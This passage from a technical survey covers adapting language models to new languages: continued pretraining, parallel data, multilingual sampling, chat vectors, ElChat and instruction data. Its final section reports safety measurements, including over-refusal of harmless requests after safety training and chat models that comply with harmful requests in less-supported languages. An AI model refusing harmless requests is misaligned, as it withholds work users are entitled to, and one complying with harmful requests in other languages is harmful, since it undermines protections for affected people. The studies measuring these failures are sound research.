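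A single score can understate what an adapted model can do. The ABEJA model's accuracy on Japanese mathematics was 32.8%, compared with 76.0% for the Qwen model it started from. When it reasoned in English, however, it solved 83.2% of the same Japanese problems, more than Qwen's 71.2%. It also solved 71.2% of the Spanish problems when it reasoned in Japanese, so it could write solutions in Japanese. The low score may therefore come from how the model formatted its answers to that particular prompt. For example, the scoring program may not have found the final number. ELYZA's results also suggest a formatting problem, since it did much worse on English questions than on Japanese ones when it answered both in English.

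Wilie and colleagues found that training on data in only one language can hurt performance in others, so developers who want to improve reasoning after adaptation should be careful with such data.

### Whether parallel text connects the languages

Parallel text presents the same content in two languages, so training on it could help a model use its English knowledge. Fujii and colleagues tested this by adding about 22 million Japanese-English sentence pairs to the training data for the version of Swallow without vocabulary extension. Translation scores improved by 9% to 24% into Japanese and by 14% to 51% into English. Translation into English had become worse in the ordinary Swallow models.

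Fujii and colleagues found that simply joining each sentence to its translation and mixing these pairs into the rest of the text from the start worked well for translation. So did a separate first stage in which the model followed instructions to translate. Scores on the other tasks moved by up to 15% in either direction, with no consistent pattern across the three model sizes, so they found no evidence that the sentence pairs improved anything except translation.

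The subject of the parallel text may matter. Zhao and colleagues mixed half a billion tokens of English biomedical text with the same amount of various other data, then tested whether the model could answer Japanese questions about the English text. Biomedical translations helped even though the researchers had removed every document used in the test, but the gain was only about 3 points. Plain Japanese biomedical text and text in Latin letters helped less, and translations from the general web or other sciences didn't help. The model probably needs to learn the Japanese words for the concepts in a question, and general translations contain few of them.

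Training on text that switches between languages, or with objectives that align individual words, may connect languages better than training on ordinary sentence pairs. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) got their most promising results from these two methods in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*

The Slovene model GaMS3 uses parallel text on a larger scale. Its developers adapted Gemma 3 12B by training it first on 12.8 billion tokens of English and Slovene, then on about 121 billion tokens of mostly Slovene, English, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian text. They intended the first stage to ease the shift from mostly English to mostly Slovene training. Depending on the source, they alternated paragraphs in the two languages, placed a whole document after its translation, or kept the two versions as separate training examples.

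*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* compares only finished models, so its results can't isolate the effect of the parallel stage. The paper reports that GaMS3 scored higher than Gemma 3 12B in English-to-Slovene translation and on most Slovene benchmarks. Scores on easy science questions, for example, rose from 69.4% to 77.4%. But arithmetic fell from 74.3% to 68.9%, and scores on a test of common misconceptions fell slightly. Only these two benchmarks had solved examples in the prompt, and the developers suspect that GaMS3 handles such prompts less well. The drop in arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that the model lost reasoning ability.

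About 90% of GaMS3's parallel text was English Wikipedia paired with a machine translation into Slovene. This text connects the two languages and also states the facts in Slovene, so the model doesn't have to transfer them from English. If developers know which facts users will need, translating English text that contains them is probably more reliable than adding unrelated sentence pairs. The drawback is less natural language. The GaMS3 developers found that the model's Slovene read slightly more like machine translation than that of their earlier models, and they blame the translated data, especially the chat examples.

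## Adapting one model to hundreds of languages

Most languages have too little text for a separate adaptation to make sense. Imani, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected text in 2,266 languages from about 150 sources for *Glot500*, but only 511 of them had more than 30,000 sentences after cleaning. Developers therefore often train one model on many languages at once, hoping that training on one language will improve the model's performance in related ones. The languages must then share a training budget, a vocabulary and the model's weights.

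### How often each language appears

If developers sampled text in proportion to the size of each corpus, the model would hardly ever encounter the small languages. A common remedy is to draw language ℓ, which has n(ℓ) sentences, with probability

p(ℓ) = n(ℓ)^α / Σ n(k)^α.

Shares are proportional to corpus size when α = 1 and equal across languages when α = 0. Imani and colleagues used α = 0.3. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2024) used the same value in *MaLA-500* when they adapted Llama 2 7B on the same collection. They report that it contains between 10,000 and 63 million sentences per language.

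If a mix contained only the smallest and largest of these, sampling in proportion to size would draw about 0.016% of the sentences from the small language. With α = 0.3, the weights are 10,000^0.3 ≈ 15.85 and 63,000,000^0.3 ≈ 218.7, so the small language's share rises to 15.85 / 234.5 ≈ 6.8%.

The drawback is that small corpora are repeated many times. In the sampled MaLA-500 corpus, the smallest languages have 600,000 sentences and the largest have 8 million. In one pass, the model therefore trains on each sentence of a 10,000-sentence corpus about 60 times, but on only about an eighth of the largest corpus. Repeating a single corpus stops helping after about 40 passes, so much of this repetition is probably wasted.

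A method called UniMax limits the repetition directly. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to cap each language at about 1.07 billion tokens and four passes over its corpus. This cut Afrikaans from 5.3 billion tokens to about 1.07 billion and raised Tswana from 92 million to 368 million, so the ratio between them fell from 58:1 to 3:1. But the method can do little for the smallest corpora, because four passes over 10,000 sentences still provide only 40,000.

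### Unfamiliar scripts

Imani and colleagues started from the smaller version of XLM-R, an encoder trained on about 100 languages. Its tokenizer replaced characters from scripts it didn't cover with an "unknown" token, so the model received almost no information from text in Thaana, the script of Dhivehi. They added 151,000 tokens to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on 511 languages. The score for labeling names in Dhivehi text rose from 0 to 50.9. On topic classification, the average score rose from 13.7 to 46.6 in languages new to the model and from 51.3 to 54.7 in those it already covered.

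Llama 2's byte tokens cover any script but produce very long sequences. For MaLA-500, Lin and colleagues trained a new tokenizer with 250,000 tokens on text in 534 combinations of language and script, an average of fewer than 500 tokens for each. Merging it with Llama 2's tokenizer gave a vocabulary of 260,164 tokens, which shortened Oriya text by 88% and English text by 8%. Languages whose text shrank more also tended to gain more on topic classification (a correlation of 0.53), while the size of a language's own corpus was only weakly correlated with its gain (0.13). This may be partly because Llama 2 was worst at the languages it encoded in bytes, so they had the most room to improve.

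MaLA-500 trained the vocabulary vectors fully but changed the layers only through rank-8 LoRA. The resulting model predicted text in the 534 languages better than Llama 2 did. But when Ji, Li and colleagues later tested it on translation for *EMMA-500* (2024), its average chrF++ scores were only about half of Llama 2's (6.4 against 15.1 from English, and 15.4 against 30.3 into English).

### EMMA-500

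Ji and colleagues adapted Llama 2 7B again, with full training and a more varied mix of data. Their corpus, MaLA, contains 74 billion whitespace-separated tokens in 939 languages. They trained on the 546 languages with more than 100,000 tokens. MaLA's documents average 90 tokens, compared with 20 in the Glot500 corpus, so the model can learn from longer contexts.

They set sampling rates by hand for groups of languages. They used a tenth of the general English text, half of the text in other large languages, and 5, 20 or 50 copies of the text in successively smaller ones. This raised the smallest group from 0.13% to 6.4% of the multilingual text. The multilingual text made up 56% of the final mix. Another 17% was instruction data, 15% code, and 12% books and scientific papers, which they added partly to prevent forgetting.

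The run used 200 billion Llama 2 tokens, an average of less than 0.4 billion per language. Llama 2's tokenizer splits most non-English words into several tokens, so the run probably ended before one full pass through the training mix and repeated the smallest languages fewer than 50 times.

The table shows scores before and after adaptation for three of the paper's five groups of languages. The first row is the total loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

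| Test | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 146 → 82 | 206 → 123 | 196 → 109 |
| Translation from English (chrF++) | 24.4 → 42.4 | 13.7 → 32.1 | 7.9 → 21.3 |
| Translation into English (chrF++) | 39.0 → 53.7 | 29.8 → 46.2 | 23.4 → 36.2 |
| Topic of a sentence (SIB-200, %) | 26.6 → 32.8 | 22.1 → 31.0 | 19.0 → 27.6 |
| Topic of a Bible verse (Taxi1500, %) | 19.5 → 23.7 | 18.5 → 22.8 | 17.4 → 19.3 |

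Every group improved on every test. The gains in translation are the most impressive, but according to a footnote in *EMMA-500*, the training data deliberately included parallel text, so the model had trained on this task. The topic classification scores remained low, given that guessing yields about 14% on SIB-200 and 17% on Taxi1500. The average on the Belebele reading test rose from 26.3% to 26.8%, where guessing yields 25%. Arithmetic improved from 6.7% to 17.0%, but that test covers only ten languages, all fairly large.

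### Llama 3 and text in 2,507 language pairs

In *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) moved to newer base models and tested the effect of parallel text. They compiled 426 billion tokens of translations in 2,507 language pairs and used a sample of them. Each training document joined ten sentence pairs from one language pair, with a language code before each sentence.

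They adapted Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B twice each, training all the weights and keeping the original tokenizer. The monolingual mix contained web text, instructions, code, books and papers, and the bilingual mix contained the same kinds of data plus the translations. The table gives averages over all the languages in each test.

| Model | Training tokens | From English (chrF++) | Into English (chrF++) | Cause and effect (XCOPA, %) | SIB-200 (%) | Belebele (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
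|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none added | 24.1 | 43.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 | 40.7 | 27.5 |
| Monolingual mix | 419B | 38.3 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 39.7 | 23.5 |
| Bilingual mix | 671B | 42.2 | 54.3 | 66.8 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | none added | 24.7 | 44.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| Monolingual mix | 419B | 37.4 | 48.1 | 65.4 | 26.2 | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| Bilingual mix | 671B | 42.1 | 53.5 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 37.0 | 23.9 |

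Both mixes greatly improved translation, and the bilingual mix added another 3 to 5 points. Ji and colleagues call this a controlled comparison, but the bilingual runs were also 60% longer, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. With both base models, the bilingual mix also beat the monolingual one on XCOPA, Taxi1500 and tests of story endings, inference between sentences and science questions. Most of these gains were under 2 points, but Taxi1500 scores rose from 22.3% to 25.1% for Llama 3 and from 19.7% to 24.9% for Llama 3.1.

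Ji and colleagues conclude that parallel text helps low-resource languages in particular. When they adapted Llama 3, its score for translation from English into these languages rose from 25.8 to 41.3 with the monolingual mix and to 45.2 with the bilingual mix. But the bilingual mix's 3.9-point advantage is nearly the same as its average advantage across all languages. The low-resource group also can't consist mainly of the hardest languages, since the unadapted Llama 3 scored higher on it than on all languages together. The same model scored only 14.3 on the low-resource group in the 2024 paper.

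The losses were largest in languages that Llama 3 already handled well. On Belebele, English fell from 74.6% to 56.0% with the monolingual mix and 56.8% with the bilingual one, so adding parallel text did little to reduce the loss. French and Italian fell by 10 to 14 points, while Khalkha Mongolian, Northern Sotho and Plateau Malagasy gained between 3 and 8 points.

Ji and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 and 3.1 are harder to adapt than Llama 2 because they were pretrained for much longer. This fits the scaling results for overtrained models, but the comparison with Llama 2 exaggerates the difference. Llama 2 scored close to chance on Belebele and solved few of the arithmetic problems, so its scores had little room to fall.

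### African languages

Yu and colleagues trained on fewer languages with more text for each. Their main mix had about 25 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages, with about a billion each in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. It also had about 2 billion tokens of code and mathematics and 0.3 billion of text that GPT-4.1 had translated, mainly into African languages. The table shows average scores before and after training.

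| Base model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 68.1 → 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 → 47.9 | 59.1 → 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 76.9 → 71.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 78.1 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 83.4 → 79.9 |

Qwen3 8B started with the lowest average score on African languages and finished slightly above Gemma 3 12B. Yu and colleagues conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than its initial knowledge of the languages, which agrees with the Estonian results for Llama and Apertus.

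The code, mathematics and translations mainly helped with reasoning. Training Gemma 3 12B only on ordinary text lowered its arithmetic score in African languages from 24.1 to 23.8, while training it on the full mix raised the score to 30.9. Adding 456 million tokens of filtered sentence pairs to the full mix lowered the score to 29.6 and didn't improve translation. Yu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more sensitive to noisy translations, so the benefit of parallel text in the Llama 3 runs may not carry over to a mix that already contains good synthetic translations.

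Yu and colleagues also extended a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 20 to 50 African languages. The average score for the first 20 stayed at 58.3, so adding languages did them no measurable harm at this scale. Training on only those 20 had not helped the 30 new languages, whose average was 32.3 before and 32.0 after. Including text in the new languages raised their average to 48.6.

### Joint training or separate models

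The curse of multilinguality is the loss in performance that results when languages share a model of fixed size. Measuring it requires comparing a joint model with separate models trained on the same text.

Imani and colleagues trained separate models for six of their languages and compared each with the joint model, measuring how often the correct translation of a Bible verse ranked in the top ten. Southern Quechua scored 33.4% alone and 56.2% in the joint model, which was also trained on the closely related Cuzco Quechua. Tatar and Tedim Chin gained about 8 and 12 points from joint training. But Mayangna, which had no close relative in the corpus, fell from 46.4% to 31.8%. Imani and colleagues chose these six languages as illustrations, so the results don't show how common each outcome is.

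Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, also trained joint models on their 12 languages, with the same amount of text per language as the separate models. The separate models were mostly better at grammar and at predicting sentences. Northern Sámi, which had the least text (75 million tokens), benefited most consistently from joint training. The joint models also kept more of their English ability, and the upscaled ones often did better than separate models at predicting whole paragraphs in the smaller languages. All these models had fewer than 600 million parameters, so competition for capacity was probably stronger than it would be in an 8B model.

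Grouping languages by family is a compromise, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ahuja and Blevins's Gemma 3 models for individual language families kept more reading comprehension than their joint model but translated worse. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared English with a language from the same family as the main source of help for smaller languages. English generally worked well, but similarity between languages mattered more when the smaller languages had very little text.

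A separate model therefore usually works better for a language with billions of tokens, if a developer can afford to train and run one. Joint training makes most sense for a language with little text and a close relative in the training data.

### What the tests can show

The number of languages in a model's name is a poor guide to how many it has been properly tested on. The tests used for EMMA-500 cover 1,507 languages for classifying Bible verses by topic, about 200 for translation and for classifying ordinary sentences by topic, 122 for reading comprehension and 10 for arithmetic. The sentence classification test (SIB-200) and the reading comprehension test (Belebele) both take their text from the translation test (FLORES-200). The training corpus of MaLA-500 included the SIB-200 sentences, though without the topic labels.

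Topic classification is a particularly unstable measure. With three solved examples in the prompt, Lin and colleagues reported 57.0% for MaLA-500 on SIB-200 and 42.1% for Llama 2. Ji and colleagues used the same number of examples but measured 19.3% for MaLA-500 and 22.4% for Llama 2, reversing the order. The two papers tested somewhat different sets of languages, but that can't explain gaps this large. In the Llama 3 experiments, the model trained on the bilingual mix scored 21 points lower on SIB-200 than the one trained on the monolingual mix when the base was Llama 3, and 36 points higher when it was Llama 3.1. Knowledge of 200 languages can't plausibly have changed in opposite directions. The scores more likely depend on how each model assigns probability to the label words in the prompt. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model fails to recognize content words, although a high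 score does show that it recognizes some.

Testing on religious text causes different problems. Taxi1500 has only 111 test verses per language, so a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The text can also differ from everyday writing, and even from other religious text. For Acholi, a language of Uganda and South Sudan, Imani and colleagues trained mostly on Jehovah's Witnesses publications and tested mostly on a Bible translation that spells some words differently, so a poor result may reflect spelling conventions. Bible tests also don't show whether a model can handle a news report or a medical question.

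Translation from English is the most informative of the widely available tests because the model has to write in the language. EMMA-500's chrF++ score in low-resource languages rose from 7.9 to 21.3, which shows that it learned to produce more of the right character sequences and words. But 21.3 is still low, and partly correct words raise a chrF++ score, so the output may be of little use to a reader. Only speakers of the language can judge that. Ji and colleagues relied on automatic tests because recruiting qualified speakers of so many languages was impractical, and they say their Llama 3 models aren't ready for real-world use. Even with automatic tests, Yu and colleagues could evaluate only 5 of the 30 languages they added: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof.

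## Giving the adapted model instruction following

After continued pretraining, a base model still only continues text, so if a user asks it in Slovene how to cook rice, it may write more questions instead of an answer. To get an assistant, developers can instruction-tune the adapted base model, run continued pretraining on a finished chat model, or transfer a chat model's behavior to the adapted model by adding and subtracting weights.

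The conventional route is to instruction-tune the adapted base model. After continued pretraining, the GaMS3 developers fine-tuned their model in two stages on more than 200,000 English and Slovene examples. Developers usually also train assistants on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but Slovene had no such data, so the second stage used more chat examples. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* reports that the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-4o in a public arena where users compare answers. Most languages have far less instruction data than this, so the other two routes are attractive.

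### The chat vector

Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and as a chat model trained from it. The difference between their weights contains everything that instruction tuning and preference training changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, add this difference to an adapted version of the same base model:

θ(new) = θ(adapted) + θ(chat) − θ(base).

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the chat model and 0.47 after continued pretraining. Its new value is 0.47 + 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.53, which is the base value plus the changes from continued pretraining (−0.03) and chat tuning (+0.06). This step needs no further training and no instruction data in the target language.

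The method relies on each change having the same effect whether or not the other is present. If a is the language change, c the chat change and f any score the model computes, then up to second order

f(θ + a + c) ≈ f(θ + a) + f(θ + c) − f(θ) + aᵀHc,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The last term is the interaction between the two changes. It is small if both changes are small, or if they affect parts of the network that work independently of each other. A long adaptation makes a larger, so the chat change is more likely to misfire.

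Extending the vocabulary causes a more basic problem, because neither of Meta's models has vectors for the new tokens and their vocabulary matrices no longer match the adapted model's in size. When Huang and colleagues added a Mistral chat vector to Breeze, a Chinese adaptation of Mistral 7B with a different vocabulary, they left out both vocabulary matrices and added the rest of the vector at half strength. The resulting model still scored 7.77 out of 10 for answer quality, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version.

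Their main experiment adapted Llama 2 13B to Traditional Chinese on 3.1 billion tokens. They compared the chat vector with fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples written by GPT-4, and repeated most of the tests on an existing model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 translated questions. GPT-3.5 judged the safety of their replies to 1,400 prompts on topics such as insults and crime, and the table gives the average share it judged unsafe.

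| Model | Answer quality (0–10) | Unsafe replies (%) | Safety replies in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Llama 2, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| Adapted Llama 2 + chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1 | 62.6 |
| Adapted Llama 2, fine-tuned + chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4 | 100 |
| Llama 2 chat model, adapted and fine-tuned | 6.46 | 7.9 | 99.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 7.58 | 1.7 | 100 |
| Chinese-LLaMA + chat vector | 7.07 | 0.7 | 20.9 |
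| Chinese-LLaMA + half the vector | 4.61 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned + half the vector | 7.89 | 0.4 | 100 |

The chat vector alone did better than fine-tuning on the first model and worse on the second, so it can replace weak instruction data but not necessarily good data. Its low unsafe rate on Chinese-LLaMA is less impressive because only about a fifth of those replies were in Chinese. Halving the vector restored the Chinese replies but greatly reduced safety and quality. Only the model with both fine-tuning and the vector did well on safety, quality and replying in Chinese, which suggests combining the two when any instruction data exist.

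The vector also preserved English. In a 7B version, Llama 2's chat model scored 7.91 for answer quality on the English questions, compared with 7.04 for the adapted model with the chat vector and 1.64 for the adapted model after Chinese fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also report that the vector doesn't erase knowledge, but their evidence is a multiple-choice test on which every version scored 26% to 27%, about the same as guessing.

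Results on newer models are mixed. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese on 784 million tokens, about a fifth of them English. With the chat vector added, the 8B model scored about 2 points higher on Hong Kong benchmarks than the official chat model used to make the vector. The 30B mixture-of-experts model scored 1.9 points lower than its official chat counterpart, mainly because of English exam questions, where it had trouble ending around 4% of its replies. Continued pretraining had also improved its score by only 0.8 points, compared with about 2 for the 8B model, which left a smaller gain to offset any damage from the merge.

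These models reason in writing before they answer, and the chat vector also transferred the donor's reasoning language. On an arithmetic problem in Cantonese, the merged 8B model reached the right answer but reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did. Multiple-choice scores don't measure which language a model reasons in.

### Adapting the chat model directly

The chat vector requires a base model, but some developers release only the chat version, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ElChat, a method that starts from the chat model. The paper tests ElChat on Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, training only on raw text.

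ElChat first adds 10,000 target-language tokens to the chat model's vocabulary, initializing each new embedding as the mean of the embeddings of its original subwords. It then trains the model on 500 million tokens, updating only the vocabulary matrices, the first two layers and the last two layers. This training damages the model's chat behavior, which ElChat repairs in two ways.

- It merges the trained layers with the original chat model's, using SLERP. The outermost layers keep 70% of the adapted weights and the next ones keep 50%.
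- It copies back the chat model's embedding and output vectors for the special tokens that mark where each turn in a conversation begins and ends.

For comparison, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the base model the same training and added the chat vector, which is the chat model's weights minus the base model's. Training left the middle layers unchanged, so both methods end up with exactly the chat model's weights there. The methods can therefore differ only in four layers and the vocabulary vectors, and the comparison may not predict the results of a long run that trains every weight.

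The table gives percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is out of 5. AlpacaEval is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's. Most scores are averages over the seven adapted models, but AlpacaEval covers three languages and MGSM two.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: chat model / chat vector / ElChat | Llama 3.1 8B: chat model / chat vector / ElChat |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions (IFEval) | 70 / 39 / 54 | 73 / 38 / 47 |
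| English arithmetic (GSM8K) | 70 / 50 / 70 | 84 / 33 / 58 |
| English conversation (MT-Bench) | 4.19 / 3.31 / 3.61 | 3.93 / 3.04 / 2.92 |
| English open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 30.8 / 2.1 / 16.6 | 34.4 / 2.6 / 2.2 |
| Bengali arithmetic (MGSM) | 23 / 60 / 46 | 30 / 31 / 51 |
| Telugu arithmetic (MGSM) | 6 / 27 / 35 | 12 / 24 / 41 |
| Truthfulness, target language (TruthfulQA) | 36 / 56 / 56 | 36 / 25 / 37 |
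| Harmless over hateful text (ToxiGen) | 9 / 22 / 16 | 9 / 19 / 15 |
| Harmless over hateful text (ImplicitHate) | 9 / 20 / 15 | 9 / 16 / 13 |

ElChat preserved instruction following and arithmetic better than the chat vector did, but neither method preserved all of the chat model's abilities. On Llama 3.1, the win rate on open-ended requests fell from 34.4% to about 2% with both. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe ElChat as competitive on these requests, but this is true only in comparison with another model whose win rate had also fallen sharply.

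The safety scores are weak evidence of whether the models would refuse a harmful request. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate measure how likely a model is to produce a harmless sentence rather than a hateful one, and every model still heavily favored the hateful ones. The chat vector did slightly better than ElChat on both, because merging pulls ElChat back toward the chat model, which scored worst. The TruthfulQA averages hide large differences between languages. With ElChat, Llama 3.1 scored 15% in Gujarati and 65% in Telugu, and after plain continued pretraining it scored 0% in Amharic and 94% in Sinhala. These gaps are too large to reflect differences in truthfulness and probably come from the models habitually favoring one answer.

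The chat vector and ElChat performed about equally well overall on tasks in the target language. With Qwen2.5, translation from English (chrF) averaged 18.9 for the original chat model, 33.9 for the chat vector and 38.8 for ElChat, while reading comprehension scores were 50%, 75% and 69%, respectively. With Llama 3.1, the chat vector translated better but scored below the original chat model on multiple-choice questions. Both methods kept the benefit of the larger vocabulary and generated text two to six times as fast as the original chat models.

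Without the step that copies back a handful of token vectors, ElChat's arithmetic score on Llama 3.1 fell from 58% to 37%, and without merging it fell to 40%. Copying them back probably helps because raw text contains no turn markers, so training on it steadily lowers the markers' scores as possible next tokens, and the model becomes worse at stopping when it should. *InstructionCP* (Chen, Hwang and Lee) addresses the same weakness during training by putting the chat template into the continued pretraining text, which keeps the markers in use.

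The results were different for Qwen3 14B, which Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted to Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. ElChat again scored far higher than the chat vector in English instruction following (60% against 30%, compared with 65% before adaptation), but continued pretraining with the original vocabulary and no repair scored 61%. This simpler method also won 20% of the open-ended comparisons, while ElChat won 9%. ElChat lowered several Bengali and Telugu scores, by as much as 18 points on exam questions, whereas training without new tokens left them about the same. Qwen3 already knew both languages, so the larger vocabulary had probably become the main source of damage. ElChat was still better at Bengali arithmetic (48% against 30%). For a recent multilingual model, a developer should try plain continued pretraining of the chat model first and extend the vocabulary only if the extra speed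 justifies the lower scores.

### What Basque speakers preferred

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison of starting points. The team started with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the base model adapted to Basque, and Meta's chat model. They trained each on different combinations of Basque text (3.5 billion tokens), English instructions and Basque instructions, which gave 18 models including the original chat model. The text and instructions were mixed together rather than used in separate stages. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared the models' answers and gave 12,890 judgments on content and language quality.

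Starting from the chat model worked better than teaching a base model to follow instructions, but the experiment's design favored this result. Sainz and colleagues had Meta's chat model generate all the English instructions and answers, to avoid bringing in knowledge from a stronger model, so the base models could only learn to imitate the chat model. For the chat model, the same examples served as replay and helped preserve its existing behavior while it trained on Basque text. A developer with a large set of excellent instructions might find a smaller difference, but few languages have such a set.

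Raw Basque text was essential. When a model had no other Basque in its training, adding this text raised benchmark accuracy by up to 12 points and the arena score by more than 300. A model that started from the adapted base gained little from training on the same text again and sometimes got worse.

### Translated, synthetic and native instructions

Basque instructions mattered less than Basque text. Sainz and colleagues found that instructions in English or Basque helped, and that combining the two gave the most consistent results across benchmarks and human judgments. But their 70B model, trained from Meta's chat model without any Basque instructions, came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the arena.

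The quality of translated instructions depends on the translator. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) translated two English instruction sets, one with 9,500 hand-curated examples, using a machine translation system that scores 19.3 BLEU into Basque. Sainz and colleagues instead translated with their adapted base model, giving it a few examples in the prompt, because ordinary translation systems work sentence by sentence and struggle with requests that contain code. Even good translations can leave traces in the model's style, as the GaMS3 developers found with their chat data.

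Instructions written by speakers avoid this problem but are scarce. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the Aya Dataset, a multilingual collection, has only 472 in Burmese. None of these experiments compares native with translated instructions while holding the number and topics constant, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

For models that reason before answering, fine-tuning on poor instruction data can be worse than not fine-tuning at all. After adding the chat vector, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their Cantonese models on 74,865 examples to teach them translation and reasoning in Cantonese. Much of this data was machine-translated because no native Cantonese reasoning data existed. The average benchmark score fell by 20.5 points for the 8B model and 12.5 for the 30B.

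The two models failed in different ways. The 8B model skipped reasoning on 64.5% of prompts after training on data in which a quarter of the examples had no reasoning. Those examples were meant to preserve its ability to answer directly. The 30B model was trained on Cantonese reasoning that averaged 138 tokens in translation examples and 699 in the rest, compared with about 3,000 in the English data. Its reasoning on open-ended prompts shrank to about a tenth of its former length. On benchmarks, a quarter of its replies hit the length limit, mostly because it reached an answer and then kept reconsidering it.

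Cheng and colleagues repaired much of this with further training. Preference training, in which a judge model ranked the models' own answers, recovered about half of the 8B model's loss. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = m × g × (½ × task score + ½ × style score),

where g is 1 if the reply has a proper reasoning section and 0 otherwise, and m falls from 1 toward 0 as the reply departs from the requested language and script. Because m multiplies everything else, a correct answer reasoned in the wrong language earns little or nothing.

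The 30B model finished at 73.2, still 1.2 points below its score right after the chat vector was added, and the 8B model didn't fully recover either. The extra stages taught the models to reason in Cantonese, but they took nearly 1,500 GPU-hours for the larger model, while adding the chat vector had required no training. For a developer who needs only the final answers in the target language, the extra stages aren't worth the compute. They make more sense when users will read the reasoning, or when the model is to produce training data for its successor, as Cheng and colleagues intend.

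## Refusals, safety and values in the target language

A developer who turns an adapted model into an assistant must also decide which requests it should refuse. Most safety training uses English examples, so the model has to apply what it learned in English to the new language.

### What safety tests measure

Papers use the word "safety" for at least four different measurements. Attack success is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and is usually tested with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. Toxicity and bias tests assess the text a model writes or prefers, for example whether it continues a sentence with an insult. Tests of stated values record the model's answers to opinion questions like those in a public survey.

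Safety training can improve a model on one measure and make it worse on others. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Apertus 8B on safety examples in 44 languages. In languages other than English, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. But the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 10.3% to 13.4%, and its score on a multilingual toxicity test, where lower is better, rose from 4.7 to 11.7.

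Low attack success can also mean that the model cannot write a usable answer. A model that becomes more fluent in a language through adaptation may therefore give more harmful answers even if its tendency to refuse hasn't changed. A refusal in English may also be of little use to someone who wrote in Chinese, and most of the safety replies from Chinese-LLaMA with a chat vector were not in Chinese. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether the model replies in the user's language, but reports that enforcing this can make a smaller model less safe.

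Refusal counts also miss some of the helpfulness lost to safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without this training in several languages. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals accounted for most of this loss. On other requests, the safety-trained models still answered, but some of their answers were weaker.

### Why English safety training may carry over

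A model can refuse a harmful request in Slovene without having seen any Slovene safety examples if safety training has taught it to refuse whenever the middle-layer representations shared across languages indicate harm. This requires the model to map the Slovene request to nearly the same representation as its English translation.

A model can represent a language well enough to answer questions in it but not well enough to refuse harmful requests. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly answered a general-knowledge question in one language, then complied with a harmful request in the same language. They conclude that limited understanding of the language can't fully explain such failures. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because recognizing harmful intent may take a better grasp of the language than recalling a well-known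 fact.

Refusal rates can differ greatly between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 chat model rarely complied with harmful requests in English but complied with most of them in several less-supported languages. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, safety training transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

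Continued pretraining could therefore strengthen or weaken refusals. More text in the target language could bring the model's representations of that language closer to those of English, so that English safety training applies more reliably. But the same training also changes weights that refusals depend on, and ordinary web text does not train the model to refuse.

### Refusals after adaptation

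The most direct test would measure one chat model's refusals and over-refusals in both languages, before and after continued pretraining. None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison, so their evidence on the effect of adaptation is indirect.

The closest is by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, who adapted Gemma 3 base models to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. They made four passes over about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. A language model had rewritten all of this text and removed toxic material. They then instruction-tuned the adapted models on general-purpose chat data and merged them with Google's own chat version of Gemma 3:

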